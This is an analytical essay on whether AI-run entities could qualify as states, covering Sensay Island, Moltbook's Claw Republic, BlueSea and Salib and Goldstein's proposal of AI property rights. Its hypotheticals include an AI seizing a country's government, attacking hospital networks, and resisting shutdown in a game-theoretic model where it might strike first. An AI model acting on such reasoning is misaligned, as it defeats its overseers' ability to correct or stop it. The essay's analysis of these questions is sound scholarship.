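Supporters of the copies would rely on the word "exploitation". The copies work without pay, and their operators can delete them. If they are conscious, this may be a serious wrong. But the right to independence lets the people of a territory end outside rule there, and the 50,000 copies run in 12 countries where other people already live. Exploited workers are normally entitled to better treatment, not their own country, so the fitting remedy for the copies would be legal protection where they run.

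Self-determination also requires a free choice, since under the two UN human rights covenants of 1966 peoples "freely determine their political status". If 49,900 of the 50,000 copies voted for independence, the result might only reflect what the developer had trained into one set of weights. The same vote among humans would be much stronger evidence of free choice, because no single process had formed all their opinions. Copies that had lasted for years, acquired different interests and argued about independence would have a better claim to be choosing it. They would have to show largely the same things to count as a permanent population, so self-determination would not give them an easier route to statehood.

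### What the island's residents are entitled to

The 3,000 islanders are numerous enough to have a right of self-determination. The United Nations lists Pitcairn, with a few dozen inhabitants, as a non-self-governing territory. Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of about 1,500 people, voted on self-government in 2006 and 2007 and both times fell short of the two-thirds majority it had set.

The Falkland Islands are close in size to the invented case. In 2013 the islanders voted 1,513 to 3 to remain a British territory. Argentina, which claims the islands, says the residents are not a people entitled to decide, because Britain expelled the Argentine authorities in 1833 and brought in settlers. The argument would be much stronger against an AI that started 10,000 copies of itself on the invented island shortly before a referendum and let them vote.

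If the island is a colony, the residents may choose independence, free association with another state, or integration into one. If it is an ordinary part of its country, they share in that country's self-determination and have no clear right to leave. An outside ruler may not decide for them in either case.

A people may decide to have an AI govern them. Self-determination protects the choice, even if others think it foolish. It is less clear whether they can make the choice permanent, because the human rights covenants give the right to a people, which includes those who are born or grow up after the vote. Many existing states remain states even though their citizens have no peaceful way to remove their rulers. But a new claimant has to show that its people chose their status, and this would be hard to believe if they could never reverse the choice.

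If the mainland had joined the covenant that the UN Human Rights Committee monitors, the islanders would also keep their rights under it, and the AI would owe them those rights. The Committee took the view in 1997 that the covenant's protection belongs to the people living in a territory and continues when the government or even the state changes.

### If the AI governs an existing state

An AI that became the government of an existing country would avoid nearly all of these difficulties. The country would still have its people, territory, treaties and debts, so the dispute would be over who its government was, and nobody would need to apply Article 1.

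States outlast their governments. In November 2026 Afghanistan reached 80 years of UN membership (Ariana News, *Afghanistan marks 80 years of UN membership amid ongoing dispute over representation*, 2026), during which it has been a monarchy, a communist republic and, twice, an Islamic emirate. The same month, according to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), the world court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya through its army's operations in 2016 and 2017. Myanmar is still responsible, even though the army has since overthrown the civilian government of that time. An AI that took over a country would inherit liabilities of this kind.

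### The Tinoco arbitration

The *Tinoco* arbitration is the classic case on who counts as a state's government. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González. He then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and brought in a new constitution. In August 1919 he resigned and left for Europe, and his government fell the following month.

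In August 1920 the restored Congress passed a law cancelling the regime's contracts and some of its currency. The Royal Bank of Canada was left with 998,000 colones in worthless notes, and a British-owned company lost an oil concession. Britain pursued both claims, and it and Costa Rica appointed Taft, by then Chief Justice of the United States, as arbitrator.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government had been unconstitutional and that Britain could not rely on it after refusing to recognise it. In *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (Reports of International Arbitral Awards, 1923), Taft rejected both arguments. He reasoned that a revolution always breaks the old constitution, so no revolution could produce a new government if that government had to comply with it. He asked instead whether the regime had "really established itself", so that everyone within its reach accepted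 its control and no rival claimed to govern.

Tinoco's regime passed this test of effective control. For two years the courts had sat, Congress had passed laws and nobody had mounted a serious challenge. Even the committee that later called for Tinoco's indictment wrote of his election that, "sad to relate, the country applauded!" Twenty states had recognised his government. Britain had refused to, which was evidence against its own case, but Taft found the other evidence stronger.

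Britain nevertheless lost on both claims. The oil concession was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution because only one chamber of the legislature had approved it. The bank could not recover its money from Costa Rica because it had known that the money would support Tinoco abroad. An effective government can bind its country, but only when it acts as a government and follows its own rules. Foreign lenders would have good reason to check that an AI government was doing both.

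Taft also quoted Edwin Borchard, who wrote in a treatise that a government ruling only in fact may even "alienate the national territory". If so, a usurper could perhaps grant an AI its island, and a restored government could not cancel the grant merely because a usurper had made it. The residents' right to decide would still limit what the usurper could give away.

### Legitimacy as a rival rule

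The alternative to effective control is a rule of legitimacy, under which states should recognise only governments that came to power lawfully. In 1907 the five Central American republics agreed not to recognise a government that arose from a coup until free elections had reorganised the country constitutionally. President Woodrow Wilson's administration had a similar policy, and two weeks after Tinoco's coup it announced that it would recognise only governments elected by legal and constitutional means. Britain, France and Italy also withheld recognition, so Costa Rica could not sign the Treaty of Versailles, although Tinoco had declared war on Germany.

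Taft declined to judge the merits of this policy. He held only that it was not international law, because many states had not accepted it. He added that all the other parties to the 1907 treaty except Nicaragua had recognised Tinoco after his election.

A rule that governments must come to power legitimately gives plotters a reason not to seize power. But it can also leave millions of people under a government that no other country will deal with, and a fair number of today's governments would fail it.

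The *Tinoco* award does not stop states from making legitimacy a condition of recognition as a matter of policy. Four years after the regime fell, Taft was deciding whether its acts could bind Costa Rica. He did not say that Britain should have received Tinoco's ambassador in 1918. States can accept that a regime in control of a country can bind it, and still refuse to let that regime represent the country abroad.

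### The Taliban since 2021

This is roughly how most states have treated the Taliban, who took Kabul in August 2021. The Taliban control Afghanistan, and no rival government has comparable control, so they would very probably pass Taft's test. But a diplomat appointed under the previous government still occupies the country's UN seat. The General Assembly's Credentials Committee, whose nine members include the United States, Russia and China, has put off a decision every year.

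Just Security's *A System Working* (2026), an essay by an Afghan diplomat who has served in Geneva since before the takeover, calls this a success. The writer has an obvious interest in that view, but also gives good examples of how a state can be distinct from its rulers. The Geneva mission still files the reports that Afghanistan must submit under human rights treaties, which the Taliban refuse to do. Afghanistan is responsible for the Taliban's breaches of those treaties. The country also lost its General Assembly vote in 2024 because its mission was short of money.

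In July 2025, Russia became the first state to formally recognise the Taliban government since the takeover. It was still the only one in early November 2026, according to Prokerala's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). A few days earlier, Gul Hassan, the Taliban's ambassador in Moscow, had suggested that several countries might follow (Ariana News, *Afghan ambassador says several countries may follow Russia in recognizing IEA*, 2026).

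Other governments deal with the Taliban without formally recognising them. China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan have accepted Taliban ambassadors, a step that lawyers often treat as implied recognition. Prokerala's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026) describes more cautious arrangements, in which Norway and Nicaragua have ambassadors to Afghanistan who live elsewhere, and the United States and Spain keep their embassies to Afghanistan in Doha.

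Before recognizing the Taliban, governments usually require them to form an inclusive government, respect human rights and keep the commitments they made in their 2020 agreement with the United States. None of these conditions concerns whether the Taliban control Afghanistan. On Taft's reasoning, the refusals to recognize them are therefore weak evidence that they are not its government.

The dispute over Myanmar's UN seat has followed a similar pattern. In September 2026 the military-backed government said that the country's UN ambassador, who is loyal to the ousted leader Aung San Suu Kyi, was illegitimate (The Jakarta Post, *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision*, 2026). The General Assembly kept him anyway, and Burma Campaign UK and its allies welcomed the decision. The generals have a weaker claim than the Taliban under either rule, since armed opponents hold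 much of the country.

If voters approved a constitutional amendment that put an AI in office, other governments would have little to dispute, and most would probably continue relations as before. If the AI displaced a government whose ministers fled and still claimed office, the Taliban's experience would be the best guide. Foreign governments would trade with the AI, send it envoys and hold the country to its treaties, but they might deny it the country's UN seat for years. They have told the Taliban which reforms might win recognition, but if they objected to an AI government because an AI ran it, only the AI giving up power would satisfy them.

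## Three claims already made for AI-run states

No AI has yet taken over a country, but people have announced AI-run states, and three of these resemble this report's hypothetical claimants. Sensay Island has an AI government but almost no residents, the Claw Republic is a group of AI agents without land, and BlueSea was going to be a data centre on a barge. None comes close to being a state, but a more serious claimant would probably repeat some of their arguments.

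### Sensay Island

Dan Thomson runs Sensay, a London company whose chatbots imitate particular people. *Sensay Island is world's first AI-governed nation* (Palamountain, 2025) describes Thomson's plan for a 3.4-square-kilometre island in the Philippine province of Palawan. Seventeen chatbots based on historical figures would govern it, with Marcus Aurelius as president, Winston Churchill as prime minister and Sun Tzu as defence minister. The company would buy the island and adopt a charter in 2025, bring in observers in 2026 and open a residents' programme in 2027.

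Thomson's claims about the island's sovereignty vary. NDTV quotes the project's website as calling it a "sovereign micronation in the Philippine archipelago". VICE's *Who Needs a Human Government When You Have 17 AI Chatbots?* quotes a more modest description of a "self-declared" micronation that respects international law. In Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?*, Thomson says he wants to show governments that AI can serve as a think tank or advisory body. That goal wouldn't require a state, so the claim that needs testing is the one to sovereignty.

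It fails the first criterion, a permanent population. In a May 2026 CNN report, *He declared a new country governed by AI*, McBride put the population at "one guy called Mike", the groundskeeper. About 12,000 people had registered an interest in becoming residents, but none of them lived there. Thomson thinks the island has room for about 30 villas, mostly for visitors, and expects "e-residents" to make up most of the population. Estonia has more than 100,000 e-residents, foreigners who use its online services, but does not count them as part of its population.

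This would be the easiest failure to fix. If a family of four lived in each villa all year, the island would have 120 people, which might be enough. If all 12,000 applicants moved in, it would have as many people as Nauru, but it would still be part of the Philippines.

Accounts of Thomson's rights to the island conflict. Tech.eu reported that Sensay had purchased it, while Thomson told McBride that he had a lease and development rights. He did not respond when CNN asked him to confirm the documents he holds, so both accounts rest on his word. The lease is more plausible, because foreigners generally cannot own land under the Philippine constitution but can lease it. The distinction does not affect statehood, since either right would exist only under Philippine law.

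Palawan's government did not reply to CNN's questions, and no Philippine authority appears to have commented publicly. This silence does not amount to consent, and the province's treatment of other small islands suggests that it has given up no authority. PCIJ's *Palawan council reverses decision to pave way for Maldivian resort on forestland* (2022) describes how a state council, chaired by the provincial governor, decides what people may build in the province. A 2018 map opened to development parts of the Culion islands that an earlier map had protected. One of the 41 islands it rezoned covers only 18 hectares, about a twentieth the size of Sensay Island. Culion is near Coron, where Thomson expects to find many of his visitors, and his villas would presumably need the same council's approval. He told Tech.eu that the project might eventually move to a more autonomous location.

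### Who carries out the chatbots' decisions?

Under the island's constitution, e-residents submit proposals, and the chatbots comment on them, review each other's comments and vote. Humans then have to carry out the decision. Thomson admitted to McBride that it was difficult to find an impartial person who would "follow every decision to the letter". He expects this difficulty to matter less once the AI has bank cards and crypto wallets and can hire its own contractors. But hiring contractors would only make the AI an employer, like the data-centre claimant, and the contractors could still turn down a job.

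According to VICE, the charter also lets a Human Override Assembly of nine elected residents overrule the chatbots if a decision creates an existential risk or fundamentally contradicts human values. The island currently has one resident, too few to fill the assembly. If the chatbots told him to clear a field and Thomson told him not to, he would presumably obey Thomson.

Alondra Nelson, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told CNN that the project was "deeply anti-democratic" because a single founder and his company were behind it. Thomson answered that e-residents can nominate new ministers and vote on them, and that he would not stop them from choosing Stalin. Article 1 doesn't require a government to be democratic, so being undemocratic does not defeat the claim. Nelson's objection does count against the AI's independence, because Thomson's company makes the ministers and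 can presumably change them or switch them off. He told Tech.eu that he stays "hands-off to minimise bias", but he still has the power to interfere.

The island's capacity for foreign relations consists of a chatbot based on Eleanor Roosevelt and what the website calls a "diplomatic outreach program". No government is known to have responded to the program.

### The Claw Republic

Moltbook is an online forum where only AI agents may post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant on its owner's computer. Within days the forum had more than 2,000 sub-forums, including the Claw Republic. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a newsletter essay, reports that a copy of Anthropic's model Claude created the republic and published a manifesto presenting it as the "first government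 & society of molts", meaning the agents on Moltbook.

By its own account, the republic has a government and a people but no land, so it fails the territory criterion. Its members ran on their owners' machines, wherever those were, and its manifesto was on a company's server. It is still worth examining because supporters of a landless AI would point to a community like this as evidence that copies can form a people and govern themselves.

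The first difficulty is finding out who was making the claim. An owner can tell an agent to post whatever it likes, give it a topic, or dictate the text. Astral Codex Ten warns that any particularly interesting post might have originated with a human. Outsiders could interfere too. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz gained access that let him pose as any agent and edit any post. Until Moltbook fixed the flaw, a stranger could have rewritten the republic's manifesto or signed an agreement in its name.

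### *The Moltbook Illusion*

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for signs of human involvement. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, in a cycle called a heartbeat, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly. An owner who tells it to post immediately disrupts that pattern.

Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

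The data covered Moltbook's first two weeks and included 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Li classified only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. None of them started with a clearly autonomous account. Li found strong signs of human origin in four and mixed evidence for a fifth, the agents' supposed secret language. The sixth was the agents' habit of writing about "my human", a phrase from Moltbook's instructions to them.

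The Claw Republic was not among the six, so the study provides a reason to doubt its origins but no finding about them. The method also has weaknesses:

- Agents can be irregular without human help. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes agents that check Moltbook every 30 minutes by default and then may or may not post. An agent that posted at random after one check in ten would have a coefficient of about 0.95, and a few unusually busy days could push it over 1.0.
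- Li had no posts whose true origin was known, and so could not measure how often the method was wrong.
- Li's main check was a shutdown after the security breach, when Moltbook reset every agent's login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes to mean that humans had hurried back. But Li explains a later surge of regular agents by saying that they had needed no manual reconfiguration. If so, they should have been back first.

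Crustafarianism shows how hard it is to determine where a single post came from. Li traced the religion to an account with irregular timing, but Astral Codex Ten mentions an owner's claim that an agent started it while its owner slept. Both could be true, since an agent might act on its own one night and on instructions the next day.

Li's 54.8% therefore probably overestimates human involvement. The study is still good reason not to treat a Moltbook post, including a declaration of statehood, as an agent's own initiative without further evidence.

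### Why human prompting matters

If an owner asked for the manifesto, the republic's founder was a person who used an AI to write it. An AI that drafts a constitution on request is no more a government than a law firm that does the same. To meet the government criterion, the republic would have to make decisions that its members obeyed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a follow-up essay, suggests asking what caused the agents' posts and what effects they have, rather than whether the agents mean what they post. For a government, the most useful effect to look for would be an agent stopping something it wanted to do because the republic had forbidden it, but there is no known example of this.

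Agents on Moltbook follow rules that come from Moltbook itself. *Form Without Function* explains that each agent regularly downloads a file of instructions from the company's server and carries them out step by step. Another file limits how often agents may post and what new agents may do. Although it governs only a website, Moltbook does far better than the republic on the checklist of effective government.

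Human prompting also affects an agent's independence, and more directly than Japan's influence affected Manchukuo's. Japanese advisers had to get ministers to do as they wished, while an owner can write the agent's words. An agent that humans set up could become independent later, as a colony can. That depends mainly on whether its owner can still direct it.

Owners could plainly control their agents on Moltbook. To sign up, a human had to send an agent to the site and then confirm ownership of it in a public post, according to the instructions that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. The shutdown also showed how little control the agents had. Moltbook went offline with the republic on it, and Li notes that every agent had to be authenticated again before it could return.

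In March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook. *Governance by Design* (2026) treats the sale as an example of a general weakness in agent societies that depend on privately owned platforms. The republic's members had no say in who acquired the platform that hosted their government. The republic would have failed the independence requirement even if its founder had written every word of the manifesto unprompted.

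The population criterion is also a problem, even if AI systems can count as inhabitants. Li classified 629 agents as autonomous in the early data, and 474 of them posted nothing in the later period. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in typical human social networks. These figures describe Moltbook as a whole, and the republic's own members may have stayed longer and replied more often. But a permanent community is unlikely to form on a forum where most users leave within two weeks and rarely answer each other.

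Counting them would be difficult too. According to Huamani, Moltbook listed more than 1.6 million agents in early February, while Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners. Nagli had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

### BlueSea

In October 2023 an outfit called Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a barge that would carry 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips into international waters. Customers could train AI models there without having to obey any country's regulations. The chips alone would have been worth about $500 million.

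Del Complex's barge did not exist. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* found that the pictures were altered photographs of the Estrella del Mar III, a real floating power station in the Dominican Republic. Del Complex, which calls itself an "alternate reality corporation", may have meant the project as satire, art or an advertisement. Several news sites reported the barge as real. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who now works on AI, asked Del Complex when the barge would use its batteries if gas turbines were already adjusting their output to match demand.

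BlueSea's claim to statehood therefore fails before the Montevideo criteria are applied. The argument still deserves an answer because someone could build such a barge. Its chips and their cooling would need roughly 14 megawatts, about a seventh of the data-centre claimant's supply.

Pereira, in *The First $500M, 10,0000 GPU, AI Sovereign Territory*, quotes an account of Del Complex's argument that each barge would be a state under the Montevideo Convention and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The barge's guards and other staff would count as its permanent population, and it would supposedly meet the other three criteria too. The argument is faulty on all four criteria.

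The guards and staff would be on the barge to do a job, like the data centre's technicians, and would presumably go home when their contracts ended. Vatican City, which Del Complex might have cited as a precedent, also ties citizenship to holding an office, but the people there belong to a community with its own law, on land that Italy gave up. Some of BlueSea's guards would also have had another allegiance. Techopedia mentions armed contractors from "partner nations", and the presence of other countries' forces is a reason to ask who is in charge.

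On territory, Del Complex cited a treaty that bars national claims to the high seas. A barge is even less like land than Sealand's tower, which stood on the seabed. The edge of the deck is a precise boundary only in the sense that any ship's side is.

Each barge would have its own charter as evidence of a government. Pereira quotes Del Complex as saying that the barge's operators "and their corporate partners" could amend it, and the residents would have no part in this. That alone would not disqualify the government, but it would let companies on land change the barge's basic law, and each company would be subject to the government of the country where it was based.

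Del Complex merely asserted the capacity for foreign relations. It also advertised "nation-state-as-a-service" to paying customers. If a customer bought a barge and set its policies, the barge would be independent only if the customer were, and a company registered in California is not independent.

All four steps depend on the assumption that a place outside every state's territory is also outside every state's law. The United States can regulate what its citizens and companies do abroad, and it restricts the export of advanced chips. A BlueSea built by Americans with American-designed chips would have had to deal with American officials before it left port. Once at sea, it would come under the same rules on flags and boarding as any other ship.

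Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* makes a different mistake. It grants that the barge may satisfy the criteria and argues that the real obstacle is recognition, since few states would want to deal with a rogue country developing dangerous technology. That prediction is probably right, but on the declaratory view, a barge that met the criteria would be a state even if no other state recognized it. BlueSea would not be a state because it has no territory, settled population or independence.

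BlueSea also has the weakest claim of the three to be an AI state, because its operators would govern the barge and the AI would be a product they sell to customers.

### Mistakes that recur

| Claim | Permanent population | Defined territory | Government | Capacity for foreign relations, including independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensay Island | Fails: one groundskeeper | Fails: the island is Philippine | Fails: the chatbots depend on humans who need not obey them | Fails: subject to Philippine law, and the founder's company controls the ministers |
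| Claw Republic | Fails: no humans, and no evidence of a lasting community of agents | Fails: none | Fails: a manifesto, with no known case of anyone obeying it | Fails: owners control the agents, and Meta controls the forum |
| BlueSea, if someone built it | Fails: guards and staff on contract | Fails: a barge | Fails: a charter that the operators and their partners can rewrite | Fails: subject to a flag state and to the countries where its operators are based |

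The most common mistake is to count people or agents who are connected with the project but do not live together anywhere. Registrations are especially poor evidence because filling in a form takes a few minutes and a single agent can open a million accounts. An assessor should ask for a list of who slept in the territory last night and how many nights each had slept there before that.

All three projects also had a founding document before they had anybody to govern. A new country may reasonably write its constitution early, but these projects used the documents as a substitute for a government. Sensay's charter provides for an assembly that nobody is there to elect, and BlueSea's would have governed a barge that nobody had built. A record of people obeying even one unpopular decision would be better evidence of a government than either charter.

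Another mistake is to treat being left alone as being independent. Thomson does not interfere with his chatbots, the Philippine authorities have apparently not interfered with him, and owners often let their agents post unsupervised. In each case, somebody could still step in without the supposed state's permission.

The label "AI-run" was also wrong or premature in every case. Sensay's chatbots are closer to advisers, and nobody has shown that the Claw Republic's agents ran anything. Much of the coverage repeated the claimants' own labels. A Tech.eu article quoted Thomson's admission that Sensay Island was "basically one hut and a caretaker named Mike", but also described the island as governed entirely by AI.

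## What meeting the criteria would give an AI-run state

Suppose the island claimant, unlike these three projects, meets every condition for statehood after its 3,000 residents vote to leave the mainland, but no government recognises it. On the declaratory view, it is still a state, with rights and duties from the day it qualifies.

### Rights that need no recognition

Article 3 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* lists what a state may do even before other states recognise it. It may defend its integrity and independence, provide for its "conservation and prosperity", organise itself as it sees fit, pass laws, run public services and decide what its courts can hear. The only limit is the rights of other states. Foreign governments that disliked the island's choice of an AI could therefore refuse to deal with it, but they could not lawfully force the island to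 choose differently.

The mainland may not be a party to the Convention, so the island would mostly rely on rules that bind every state. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from using or threatening force against the territory or independence of "any state", so the rule would cover the island even if it were not a UN member. Under customary law, the island would owe other states the same restraint and could defend itself against an armed attack.

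A separate rule, non-intervention, covers coercion short of force. RULAC's *Use of force*, a guide from a Geneva project on the law of armed conflict, quotes a UN declaration on friendly relations that bars states from using economic, political or other measures to coerce another state.

Even if the island were a state, other states could refuse it a UN seat, embassies, loans and trade. Statehood would also do little for the AI, because the rights would belong to the island. If the council and the police disconnected the AI and appointed a human governor, they would be exercising the island's right to organise itself, and the AI would have no grounds for complaint under international law.

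### Paying for the AI's wrongs

Under the International Law Commission's articles, the island would also be responsible for what the AI did as its government, even if the AI exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions. The island could hardly defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted unpredictably. If the AI broke into foreign hospital networks and caused $300 million of damage, the island would owe the equivalent of $100,000 per resident.

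The hospitals might find it harder to collect damages from the island than from a company. Foreign courts generally cannot hear claims against a state over its governmental acts, so the hospitals would probably need their own government to take up the case. In Britain, a government certificate settles whether a country counts as a state for this purpose, so the island's immunity there would depend on the British government's view, even if the island qualified as a state under the declaratory theory.

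### Cutting off the power

Statehood would matter a great deal in a dispute over electricity. Suppose the island's power plant is down for repairs, the servers that run its government get their power through a cable from the mainland, and the mainland's government wants to get rid of the AI.

| What happens | If the island is part of the mainland | If the island is a state |
|---|---|---|
| A private utility disconnects the island over unpaid bills | Commercial act | Commercial act |
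| The mainland orders the utility to stop supply until the AI leaves office | Regulation, or enforcement of a court order | Possibly unlawful intervention |
| Mainland police land and switch off the servers | Law enforcement | Use of force |
| A mainland cyberattack wrecks the island's plant | A question for the mainland's own law and human rights law | Very probably a use of force |

The second case is the hardest. States are mostly free to choose whom they trade with, and in *Nicaragua v. United States* the International Court of Justice did not regard an American trade embargo and a 90% cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota as unlawful intervention. But it defined intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, including its political system. A power cut that stopped the island's courts and administration until its government resigned would fit that definition much better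 than the cut in the sugar quota did. It would probably be unlawful, though one could argue otherwise.

The mainland would have a better defence if the island had wronged it first. A state may suspend some of its obligations to make a wrongdoer comply, if the response is proportionate and involves no force. If the AI had been attacking mainland hospitals, cutting off the electricity until the attacks stopped might be a lawful countermeasure.

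The legality of the police landing depends more directly on the island's status. Article 2(4) applies when a government sends armed officers into another state to shut down its government, but generally not when it uses force against its own population at home. Even a good historical title would not excuse the landing, because a state may not use force to recover disputed land that another state controls. Argentina considered the Falkland Islands its own when it invaded them in 1982, but the Security Council still demanded that it withdraw.

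The difficulty with the cyberattack is that "force" still has no clear definition, as Pobjie points out in *Prohibited Force*. Destroying a turbine by computer has the same result as destroying it with explosives, so most lawyers would probably treat the two alike. A command that turned the plant off for an hour would less clearly count as force.

The last column applies only if the island is a state. On the declaratory view, it applies from the day the island met the criteria. On the constitutive view, it applies only to states that have recognised the island. The mainland could then call the landing law enforcement for as long as it withheld recognition, while a neighbour that had recognised the island could call it an invasion.

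The island might have some protection even if its statehood remained in dispute. Lawyers have not settled whether Article 2(4) forbids the use of force across an established line around a political entity that is not a state. If it does, the island could object to the landing without first proving it was a state.

### Are these rights only on paper?

The main objection is that a state nobody recognises can do little with its rights. It has no vote at the United Nations, few or no allies, and no easy way to bring a case before the International Court of Justice.

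Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan's borders, is a discouraging example. It governed itself for about thirty years without recognition from any UN member. A blockade closed its road to Armenia in December 2022. The power line from Armenia failed the next month, and Karabakh's authorities said Azerbaijan would not allow repairs. Armenia sued under a treaty against racial discrimination, and the International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan to ensure free movement along the road. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the whole territory in about a day, and more than 100,000 people fled.

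Other governments had regarded Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan throughout. A supporter of the declaratory view can answer that Karabakh was never a state, because it depended too heavily on Armenia. But the mainland would surely find a similar defect in an island run by an AI.

Somaliland has a much stronger claim. It broke away from Somalia in 1991 and had governed itself for 34 years when Israel became the first UN member to recognise it, on 26 December 2025. The Security Council held an emergency meeting three days later. JURIST's *UN Security Council holds emergency meeting over Israel recognition of Somaliland* reports that Somalia's representative called Somaliland "legally incapable" of making any agreement with another country. Fourteen of the Council's fifteen members criticised Israel, according to Goobjoog News' *UN Security Council Members Condemn Israel’s Recognition of Somaliland*.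 The United States did not, but said its policy on Somaliland had not changed.

Israel and Somaliland have since dealt with each other as states. allAfrica's *Somaliland, Israel Sign Strategic Partnership As President Irro Meets Netanyahu* (2026) reports that their leaders signed a declaration on strategic cooperation in Jerusalem in June 2026. On 1 November, Israel's first ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa, Somaliland's capital. WardheerNews' *Israel Opens Diplomatic Mission in Somaliland After Historic Recognition* (2026) adds that he will live elsewhere at first, and that Somalia and the African Union still object. No other UN member appears to have recognised Somaliland.

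Recognition has not ended Somaliland's security concerns. allAfrica's *Somaliland Denies Israel Plans for Berbera Naval Base and Airport* (2026) reports that Somaliland's government has accused Somalia of interference and threats of force. A presidential adviser has asked Israel for air defences against Turkey, whose military presence in Somalia is growing.

The objection is partly right, since Israel's recognition brought Somaliland an ambassador and perhaps weapons, which decades of self-government had not. But the constitutive view has the strange implication that Somaliland became a state for Israel only when Israel recognized it, even though its people, land and government were the same as the day before.

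It also makes Somaliland's status depend on foreign elections. After Israel's vote weakened Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, Somaliland's leaders worried that his successor might reverse the recognition. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel promises Somaliland recognition will remain unchanged under new gov't* reports that Israeli sources reassured them. Article 6 of the Montevideo Convention makes recognition irrevocable, and on the declaratory view a reversal would not have changed whether Somaliland was a state.

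The declaratory reply to the objection is in Article 4, which bases a state's rights on "the simple fact of its existence" and not on its power to exercise them. Even recognised states cannot always enforce their rights. Iraq overran Kuwait, a UN member, within two days in August 1990. Kuwait's rights did not prevent the invasion, but they gave other states a lawful reason to drive Iraq out.

Governments also hold unrecognised states to international law when it suits them. In 1968 the United States condemned North Korea's seizure of an American navy ship, the *Pueblo*, as illegal, although it did not recognise North Korea. It is hard to argue that international law imposes duties on a state without also protecting it.

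The reply is correct, but it would be of little use to an AI. Kuwait's rulers escaped to Saudi Arabia and governed in exile until they could return. An AI that runs only on the island stops when its servers do, and the mainland might erase it before a legal victory came two years later. A backup abroad would help, but it would be subject to another country's law.

### Would private-law rights do instead?

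People who want a state for an AI may only want something more modest, such as letting it keep what it earns, make agreements that others honour, and stay running. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose a way to provide some of this without statehood, by giving advanced AI systems three private-law rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They aim to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

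Salib and Goldstein start with an AI whose goals conflict with ours and which could put up a serious fight, though not without losses. Humans would like to switch it off, and it would like to prevent this, so each side has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

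A contract not to fight would not solve the problem, because the winner of a war could destroy any court that might enforce it. A right not to be switched off has a similar weakness, since the AI has little reason to trust humans to respect it once doing so goes against their interests. The protection Article 2(4) would give an AI-run state has much the same weakness, because it depends on other states keeping a promise.

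Small trades are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could award damages if either side cheated. In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking. Because an attack would end the trade, peace then becomes the better choice for each side if it expects the other to keep the peace too. Without that trust, both may still attack.

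Salib and Goldstein compare this to peace between trading states. They cite research finding that countries whose economies depend on each other are less likely to fight, and a study of Indian cities in which a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious violence today. The Indian evidence is especially relevant because the traders shared cities and did not need separate states to benefit. But trade only lowers the risk of war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1913 and went to war the following year.

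The model also leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, because with steep enough discounting no number of exchanges would be enough. If each exchange is worth only a fraction *d* of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − *d*), which is above 5,000 only when *d* is more than 0.9994. With daily exchanges, peace would still be the better choice if future gains lost about 20% of their value a year, but with monthly exchanges the loss would have to be less than 1% a year. An AI that expected its developer to retrain it within a year would probably discount future gains far more steeply than either limit allows.

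Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AIs did every job better. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use its computing power for something more valuable. They concede that an AI short of energy would have the opposite incentive, because humans need energy too.

### What each claimant would gain

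Private-law rights would help the data-centre claimant most. With them, the AI could own its site, employ its 60 technicians in its own name and sue anyone who damaged its servers. The host country could still tax it, inspect it and enter the site with a warrant.

The copies claimant could rent its servers and keep its earnings, but Salib and Goldstein would not give it a right to reproduce, because AIs can copy themselves so easily that they could soon far outnumber humans. They also reject rights to self-improvement and to comprehensive privacy, and take no firm position on voting. They accept that an AI could use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needs to trade with humans. To prevent this, they suggest barring AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. Fines could deter an AI that had property to lose.

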